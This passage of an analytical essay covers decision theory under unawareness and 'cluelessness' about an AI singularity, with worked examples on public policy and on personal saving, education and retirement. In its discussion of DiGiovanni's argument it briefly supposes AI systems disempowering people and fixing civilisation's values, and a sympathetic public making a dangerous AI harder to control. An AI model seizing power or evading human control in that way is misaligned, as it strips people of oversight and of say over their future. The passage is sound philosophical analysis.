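Before the discovery, the tax has an expected score of 68 and the fund 57. Afterwards, the tax scores 53.5 and the fund about 58, so the ministry should switch to the fund. It should switch whenever the new possibility has a probability above about 18 per cent. But a large fund takes decades to build, so it may be too late to start one after the discovery. The rule covers how to revise the odds at that point, but provides no reason to start the fund earlier.

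The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that the old odds don't always have to stay fixed either, because discovering a new possibility can itself be evidence about the others. If the official thought of foreign ownership after hearing how cheaply foreign companies rent out AI workers, that news also makes it less likely that most people will keep their jobs, so the odds between the two original futures should change.

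Steele and Stefánsson also observe that people learn to recognise situations in which they are likely to be surprised. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the chance of a surprise, and *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) addresses this problem in decision theory. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the statistician who described the intelligence explosion, developed one well-known method. They estimated the chance that the next animal caught in a forest will belong to a new species by dividing the number of species caught exactly once by the total number of animals caught. If a biologist has caught 100 butterflies and 12 species have turned up only once, the chance is about 12 per cent. The method depends on the next butterfly coming from the same forest, so it would be unreliable for a singularity, which would change the conditions under which earlier observations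 were made.

Few outcomes are completely indescribable, though. *Partial Awareness* (2018) gives the example of someone who values a quantum computer more than an ordinary one without being able to define it. A government could similarly value a technology that stops ageing, or fear one that lets a single person kill millions, before anyone knew how it would work. It could plan pensions for the first and vaccine factories for some versions of the second. For outcomes that nobody can describe even this roughly, Karni and Vierø's later model lets a person assign a probability to discovering something unimagined and a value to whatever is discovered. But the model doesn't determine what either number should be.

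### Good reasons on both sides

Unforeseen effects are a problem for anyone who judges actions by their consequences, even without a singularity. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman and has no way of knowing that she will be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argued that nearly all the consequences of our actions are hidden from us in this way, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

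The philosopher Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many such cases are harmless. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than a great doctor, so he could ignore both possibilities. Greaves worried more about "complex cluelessness", where there are real reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects and it is unclear how to weigh them.

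A law giving rights to AI systems, for example, could prevent enormous cruelty if those systems can suffer, and might make them more willing to cooperate with people. But it could also make it harder to control a dangerous system that had won the public's sympathy. Nobody has a good method for weighing these benefits against that risk.

Some philosophers represent this kind of doubt with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the law is 6 units better than no law if AI systems can suffer and 4 units worse if they can't. If the probability that they can suffer is p, the expected difference is 6p − 4(1 − p), or 10p − 4. If the evidence only narrows p to between 10 and 90 per cent, the difference lies anywhere from −3 to +5. The usual rule requires an act only if it does better at every probability in the range, so it requires neither passing the law nor rejecting it.

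Adding 1 unit to the value of the law would settle a tie, but here it moves the range to between −2 and +6, which still includes zero, so the result is not a tie. Taking the midpoint of the original range, +1, wouldn't help either, because it treats a probability of 50 per cent as better supported than 30 per cent, and by assumption the evidence doesn't favour either figure.

A wide range of probabilities is a problem only when it includes the point at which the best choice changes. In the invented example of income support, automatic payments are the best choice for any chance of extreme change between about 9 and 70 per cent. Similarly, if new evidence showed that p was at least 45 per cent, the law would be required, even though p could still be anything from 45 to 90 per cent.

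### DiGiovanni's argument

Anthony DiGiovanni argues that for anyone who tries to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and for all time, the range always includes that point. On this view, such a person has no reason to prefer any action to any other. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out three premises:

1. To prefer one action on these grounds, a person must expect that an ideal version of herself, able to add up all the consequences, would find it better.
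2. If her understanding of the consequences is vague enough, she can't say which action that ideal self would favour.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences is that vague, at least partly because of unawareness.

DiGiovanni's *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) uses the example of AI control, which means keeping AI systems in check even if their goals differ from their developers'. It considers four long-run outcomes: AI systems that have disempowered people fix the values of civilisation, relatively benevolent humans do, relatively malevolent humans do, or something else happens. DiGiovanni guesses that working on AI control changes the probability of the first outcome by between −2 and +1 percentage points, and of the second by between −0.5 and +1. The work could backfire by making companies complacent or speeding up the development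 of more capable systems. Some combinations of his figures make the work good for the world, and others make it bad.

He says that he made up the numbers and that this is his point, since he has no reason to make the ranges any narrower. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, because starting with ranges on both sides of zero leads to an answer on both sides of zero. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, whom he quotes, think reasonable estimates are much less vague. In their view, no reasonable person could give any weight to the idea that spending on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100.

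DiGiovanni has a better argument against guessing what the unknown outcomes are like. The possibilities that people think of aren't a random sample of all possibilities. People who like to act tend to think of reasons why action would help, and everyone notices hypotheses that interest them or their friends. So nobody can safely assume that the outcomes missing from a list resemble those on it. He argues that nobody can assume the good and bad ones cancel out either, because discovering one new outcome should change what a person expects of the rest, though it is unclear by how much or in which direction.

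He doesn't conclude that nothing matters, since people can still care about honesty, compassion or those close to them. He also accepts that intuition is good enough for choices where people understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. A government testing its emergency payments usually meets both conditions, because it knows how banks and tax offices work and has paid benefits in earlier crises. A government trying to set the rights of digital minds for the next thousand years lacks both the knowledge and the record.

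Most of DiGiovanni's argument therefore doesn't apply to a finance ministry that cares about its own citizens over the next thirty years. Some of it still does, because a singularity could make those thirty years as unfamiliar as the distant future. Payments would still help people in the first months after a break, while most of the old institutions were working. A forecast of what people would need twenty years later would be much less reliable.

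### Acting on a best guess

The argument has attracted enough opposition that the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in doing good effectively, devoted a week in August 2026 to responses, under the name *Cluelessness Critiques Week*. One common reply is that people should act on their best guess, because they have to do something and even waiting is a bet. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't give them a reason to prefer one option over another.

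Critics also point to forecasters who beat chance on hard political questions, and argue that the same habits of mind should give guesses about the distant future some value. The evidence comes from questions that were settled soon enough to check the forecasts. It is a good reason to trust careful forecasts a few years ahead, but nobody has scored a forecast of life after a singularity.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* makes a more modest objection. Saying that nobody could form a reasonable view of a question, however carefully they investigated, is an extremely strong claim that goes well beyond saying the question is difficult. Accepting it in advance would discourage the research that might prove it wrong. This is a fair warning to anyone who treats the matter as closed, but DiGiovanni thinks that much more evidence might make some comparisons possible.

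In a comment on *Cluelessness*, a reader proposed a shortcut. If the argument is right, people can't tell what they should do, and if it is wrong, they should do what they already thought best, so they might as well do that. The shortcut works only if the first possibility contributes nothing to the decision. If the argument has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and an action is worth +2 if the argument is wrong and anything from −3 to +5 if it is right, the average lies between −0.5 and +3.5, which still includes zero. To get a clear answer, a person would have to ignore the range from −3 to +5, which is unjustified according to the argument.

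*A case for ignoring unawareness* argues on practical grounds that people should give more weight to simple, robust arguments than to long chains of speculation. It also argues that they can have reasons to prefer an action even if it isn't better on every reasonable estimate. This is sound advice for governments, because officials have to explain their decisions to voters and correct them later. "People who lose their wages need money" is a much safer basis for a law than a theory about which policy will produce the best civilisation in space. It is less clear that a simple argument about the distant future is more likely to be true than a complicated one.

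### Relying on effects that last

Another reply is to concentrate on lock-in. If a few decisions fix the course of the future, a planner could work on those and ignore the details of what comes later. DiGiovanni objects that the planner would need to be right both that the outcome is better than the alternatives and that the action will bring it about without side effects that outweigh the gain.

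MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal to spread chip production across several democratic countries illustrates both requirements. A world in which no single country controls advanced AI is probably better than one ruled by whoever develops it first, since unchecked rulers have often abused their power. It is harder to say whether more chip factories would produce such a world. They might keep power divided, or they might add competitors to a race and make everyone hurry.

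Preventing a bad lock-in is usually easier to justify than choosing a good one. A planner who wants to prevent a permanent dictatorship only has to believe that most of the alternatives are better, without describing them, while one who wants to fix the right values permanently has to know what they are. The planner trying to prevent dictatorship could still be wrong about which actions make it less likely.

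### Does keeping options open escape the problem?

If people know too little today, they could save money, do research and leave the big decisions to others who will know more. Waiting is valuable if it reveals a danger and the people who waited still control the decision, but here the decision passes to others. *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, a post on the same forum, asks why giving those people more resources should be good. They might decide badly, and the extra resources would then make the damage worse.

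Suppose resources left to later decision-makers do 10 units of good if used well and 10 units of harm if used badly. If q is the chance that they are used well, the gift has an expected value of 20q − 10, which is positive when q is above 50 per cent. If the evidence only narrows q to between 40 and 80 per cent, the expected value lies between −2 and +6. The planner now has to predict how well later people will use the resources instead of what the distant future will be like, but still can't tell whether to make the gift.

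But the new question may be easier to answer, because there is plenty of evidence about which institutions notice their mistakes and none about the best use of resources in the year 3000. Governments with independent courts, honest statistics and competitive elections tend to find out sooner when a policy is failing. If that record justified putting q at 55 per cent or more, the gift would be worth at least +1. A planner who relies on that record should give the resources to institutions that others can inspect and replace, not simply to whoever is in power.

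Knowledge can also be misused. Research into how an AI system might design a pathogen could help an attacker as well as health authorities. A public testing body is a safer investment because its results can go to regulators first.

Some ways of keeping options open don't give anyone extra power. A government that wants to attract a data centre could offer a tax exemption for ten years instead of 99. The company would probably pay less for it, but if the centre later produced a third of national income, parliament could set a new rate. With the shorter exemption, the government could lose at most part of the price and perhaps the investment, whereas the 99-year exemption could cost it most of its tax base in a future that nobody has described.

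Reversible rules are also dangerous, because anyone who gains power can reverse them. If a bare majority can amend a constitution, a better-informed parliament can correct a mistake, but an aspiring dictator can use the same power to cancel elections. The usual solution is to make ordinary policies easy to change and the procedures for changing them hard to change. Even that is a small lock-in, because it commits later generations to the belief that people should be able to correct their governments. Today's planners have to defend that belief on its merits.

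So DiGiovanni's argument still applies to keeping options open if the purpose is to do the most good for all time, since the effects on that scale are as uncertain as those of any other plan. Keeping options open is much easier to justify when a government has goals it can check within a few decades, such as keeping its citizens fed, safe and able to vote out their leaders. Research could help show how far ahead such checks remain useful. DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where new discoveries have often overturned earlier conclusions, and comparing the results with those from fields where this has rarely happened. If a method does well only where conclusions have rarely been overturned, planners shouldn't rely on it for a singularity.

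## How can individuals plan their own lives?

Most people save for themselves and their families over a few decades, so DiGiovanni's doubts about the very distant future hardly affect them. But a person has only one career and no power to tax, and the available advice is contradictory. Elon Musk claims that AI and robots will make retirement savings irrelevant, according to Fortune (2026). Others who expect the same technology warn that the next few years are the last chance to build wealth.

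### The same odds, opposite plans

Suppose a woman will live for two periods and earn a wage of 1 in each. She can save or borrow without interest, and her satisfaction in each period is the logarithm of what she spends, so each halving of her spending lowers her satisfaction by the same amount. If nothing changes, she should spend each wage as it arrives.

Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that her later wage will vanish while her savings keep their value. If she saves s, she should choose it to maximise

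ln(1 − s) + 0.8 ln(1 + s) + 0.2 ln(s)

She should save about 27 per cent of her income. If there is instead a 20 per cent chance that money will cease to matter, through abundance or catastrophe, she should borrow 11 per cent of her income.

| What might happen later | Best saving now |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0% |
| 20% chance that wages vanish | 27% |
| 20% chance that money ceases to matter | −11% |
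| 20% chance of each | 24% |
| 20% chance that wages vanish, with even odds that savings vanish too | 18% |
| 20% chance that wages vanish, but the state pays half the old wage | 8% |

So whether to save more or less depends as much on the form a singularity takes as on its probability. When both futures are equally likely, she should save almost as much as if only her wages were at risk, because saving unnecessarily means giving up some comfort, while having nothing to live on is ruinous. Logarithmic utility exaggerates this difference, since it treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. But even saving 27 per cent doesn't protect her well, because if her wages vanish, she has to live on about a quarter of what she used to earn.

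### Would savings keep their value?

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, makes the strongest case for owning capital before a singularity. Today, as machines accumulate, there aren't enough workers to use them, so each extra machine tends to add less than the one before, and wages rise. This limits how far the rich can pull ahead. If machines can replace workers, capital keeps earning as it accumulates, and people without any can't catch up by working. Almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition and saved the most, or to their heirs, unless governments taxed capital heavily.

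*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models how far people might go to get ahead before AI takes over all work. In the model, a household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when that happens, so households save about 80 per cent of output. If the AI labour is divided equally instead, saving is negative for the first five to 12 years, because people expect to be rich and start spending early. Maresca calls these saving rates extreme, and real families have expenses such as rent that limit how much they can save. The race to save is also partly futile in the model, because all households start out equal and save equally, so they give up consumption without any of them gaining a larger share.

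Asset prices may collapse even if property rights survive. Trammell and Patel expect dividends to rise but accept that share prices could fall. Under the Ramsey rule with the same numbers as before, investors want a return of 4 per cent when growth is 2 per cent, and 23.5 per cent when growth is 15 per cent. A share that pays $1 next year, with dividends growing as fast as the economy, is worth 1/(0.04 − 0.02), or $50, in the slow economy and about $12 in the fast one. Someone who had to sell as soon as she lost her job would get less than a quarter of the old price. If she could live on the returns, she would benefit from the higher rate, but because the price falls first, she would still need about $1.1 million in shares before the break to replace a salary of $60,000, compared with $1.5 million if growth stayed slow.

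Property rights might not survive either. In *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong points out that owners can lose their wealth without a revolution. If a few owners make the law and the financial system complicated enough, the rest can lose their property through due process. AI advisers would make such complexity easy to create. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic arguments about AI futures often rest on unstated assumptions, some of them absurd.

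*You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that personal wealth is unlikely to matter much after a singularity. It describes futures in which a few oligarchs own everything as a narrow range of outcomes between annihilation and abundance. Even in those futures, it jokes, a little charity from the owners of galaxies would give everyone else a moon. It advises well-off people in Silicon Valley to do something memorable in the years before the singularity instead of chasing a slightly larger fortune.

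That is reasonable advice for people who are already rich. But the post gives no probabilities, and its map of possible futures leaves out the less dramatic ones, in which AI eliminates someone's occupation when they are 52 and the rest of the economy carries on. Savings matter a lot in those futures. Oligarchs' generosity is also unreliable, for the reasons Drago and Laine give about governments that no longer need their citizens.

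Trammell and Patel separate two goals that people often confuse in the wider debate. They write that someone who wants a large share of the future economy should take unusual risks, although "you will probably go bust". There is no reason to take that gamble for someone who only wants enough to live on.

### Retirement

In *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, Denkenberger (2025) proposes that people estimate the chance that transformative AI will *not* have arrived by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would normally save. Someone who puts the chance at 50 per cent would save half as much as usual.

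The rule cuts saving too much, at least for someone with the preferences in the two-period example. Suppose she is retired in the second period and earns no wage. Normally she would save half her income. With a 50 per cent chance that money will cease to matter, she should save a third, which is two-thirds of the usual amount. If she saved less, she would be so poor in an ordinary retirement that each extra dollar would be worth a great deal to her. The rule also leaves out futures in which AI ends her career early and she has to live on her savings for longer.

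In an Advisor Perspectives column (2026), Allison Schrager, who writes about economics for Bloomberg Opinion, argues that people need to save even if AI goes well. If AI resembles past innovations, retirees will still pay for health care and help at home, which will still require costly human labour. Schrager concedes that Musk would be right if AI killed everyone, but doesn't think people should base their retirement plans on that possibility.

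Saving too little is also a worse mistake than saving too much. A worker who saves too much can retire early or spend the money at 60, but one who reaches 67 with no savings in an ordinary economy can't go back and earn them. Easy access to the money matters too, since a pension locked until 67 is little help to a worker who loses her occupation at 45.

### Education and work

Korinek lists the value of education among the things AGI would put in doubt. A degree is a bet that employers will pay extra for a skill for decades, so the risk of automation weakens the case for long courses most.

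Suppose a four-year degree costs $120,000, including lost wages, and then adds $20,000 a year to earnings for 40 years. A one-year course costs $30,000 and then adds $5,000 a year for just as long. In an ordinary future, both return almost seven times their cost. But if each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the extra pay disappears for good, the degree's expected return falls to about $116,000, slightly less than it costs, while the course's falls to about $40,000, still well above its cost.

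The degree may still be worth taking. A student who enrols loses $120,000 if the extra pay vanishes immediately, but one who skips the degree misses out on $680,000 if nothing changes. If she wants to limit her regret, she should probably enrol unless she has something better to do, and a degree she can pause or finish in stages would be even better.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* (2025) that AI lowers the value of skills it has and raises the value of those it lacks. He expects average wages to rise before they fall. If they do, a skill can be worth learning even if machines will eventually master it, provided it takes months rather than years to learn. The show notes for Future of Life Institute's *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* suggest getting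 either close to AI or far from it. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, wages outside cognitive work rise by a third, so moving away from AI pays well. But an accountant who spends five years becoming an electrician is betting that robots will improve slowly, as the labour ministry is with its retraining programme. She would risk much less by learning to manage AI systems at her current firm.

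### Debt, houses and passports

Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, suggests that long-term fixed-rate debt may be an advantage in an AI boom. If interest rates rise to 15 per cent, someone who still pays 4 per cent on an old loan can earn the difference on any money she hasn't spent. But she still owes monthly payments, and she may lose her wages during the boom. If she has kept the money in the bank, she can repay the loan, but if she has spent it because she expected debts not to matter after a singularity, she may lose her home whether or not a singularity comes.

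Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house worse suited than almost any other asset to profiting from automation, because it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. They add that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. Their argument is a good reason not to expect a house to make anyone rich. But a house also provides somewhere to live, and an owner with no mortgage needs less income if her wages stop, even if the house has lost value.

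Todd also recommends citizenship in a country likely to control AI wealth, because a government can only share profits that it can tax. If a worker's job moves from Manila to California, for example, the Philippine government may be unable to tax the profits from it. But moving abroad is hard for most people and separates them from friends and relatives who would help them in a crisis, and nobody knows which governments would share the gains. Someone who already has a right to a second passport can get one for a small fee without moving.

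In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Mowshowitz (2023) advises people to keep living normally and to avoid drastic, irreversible changes based on one prediction. He counts having children among the choices that keep their value across many futures. For example, emptying a pension, leaving a profession that is hard to re-enter, or putting off having children until it is too late can do permanent damage if no singularity comes. Investing all of one's savings in one AI company can do permanent damage even if a singularity comes, because a different company may win.

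For many people, the more basic problem is a lack of emergency savings. In a Federal Reserve survey cited by Fortune, only 55 per cent of American adults had enough to cover three months of expenses. A worker whose expenses are 80 per cent of her wage might need eight months to find a new occupation, the median expectation in the survey by Korinek and colleagues. If unemployment insurance pays half her wage for six months, she would need savings worth a little over four months of expenses. Those savings would be useful after a job loss from any cause.

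### Have people changed their plans?

The evidence is limited and mixed. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (2026) uses a survey of about 1,300 American household heads, conducted in December 2024 and again in December 2025. The share of workers who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11 to 21 per cent. Workers who feared losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect this than similar workers who didn't.

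Standard theory predicts that people who fear losing income will save more. The researchers suggest that the worried workers may already have been short of money, or expected to be soon. In 2025, being able to afford less than the year before had about twice the effect of fear of AI. The survey counted saving separately from investing, so a worried worker who moved money into shares might have reported saving less.

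*Threats of AI?*, by Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi, found the opposite in Luxembourg. Workers who thought AI and other technologies put them at greater risk paid more into voluntary pension plans, and most of the effect came from people in less stable jobs. Contributions are better evidence than expectations, but people can contribute only if they have money to spare.

Both surveys concern ordinary job loss, so they offer little evidence about how people would plan for a singularity. Neither found saving rates close to those in Maresca's model. *Worker Preparedness Across the Marshallian Runs* (Caplin, Leth-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) links a Danish survey to official records, so researchers can compare workers' expectations with what happens to them. Early results suggest that workers' mistaken beliefs about their own risks are a major source of vulnerability. A worker might therefore learn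 more from asking how long people in her occupation take to find new work than from following forecasts of superintelligence.

### What nobody can insure alone

A commenter on *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* planned to hedge against losing a job to automation by buying shares in companies developing AGI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) explains why this protects people only partly. Ordinary households can't buy much of the relevant equity, because founders and early investors own it and some of the companies that will matter may not exist yet. They bid up the AI shares they can buy. In the paper's model, when the chance of a singularity is 1 per cent each period, those shares cost about twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares do. AI agents wrote everything except the preface, in which Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, says that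 one of the paper's other propositions is wrong as written.

Small savings are a bigger obstacle. Someone with $10,000 who wants to replace a $60,000 salary at a 4 per cent return would need her shares to rise 150-fold. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, according to Trammell and Patel, and 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) warns that people with little saved at the transition could be unable to support themselves afterwards, and discusses ways for governments to redistribute the gains. Workers' savings may even help to pay for the machines that replace them. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) describes an economy that relies on those savings to finance automation until the machines' own income can do so.

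No private insurer could cover most people losing their wages at once, but a government could, by taxing the capital income that replaced those wages. In the two-period example, if the government credibly promised to replace half the woman's lost wage, the best share of her income to save would fall from 27 to 8 per cent. She could then spend about a quarter more today, whether or not the break came.
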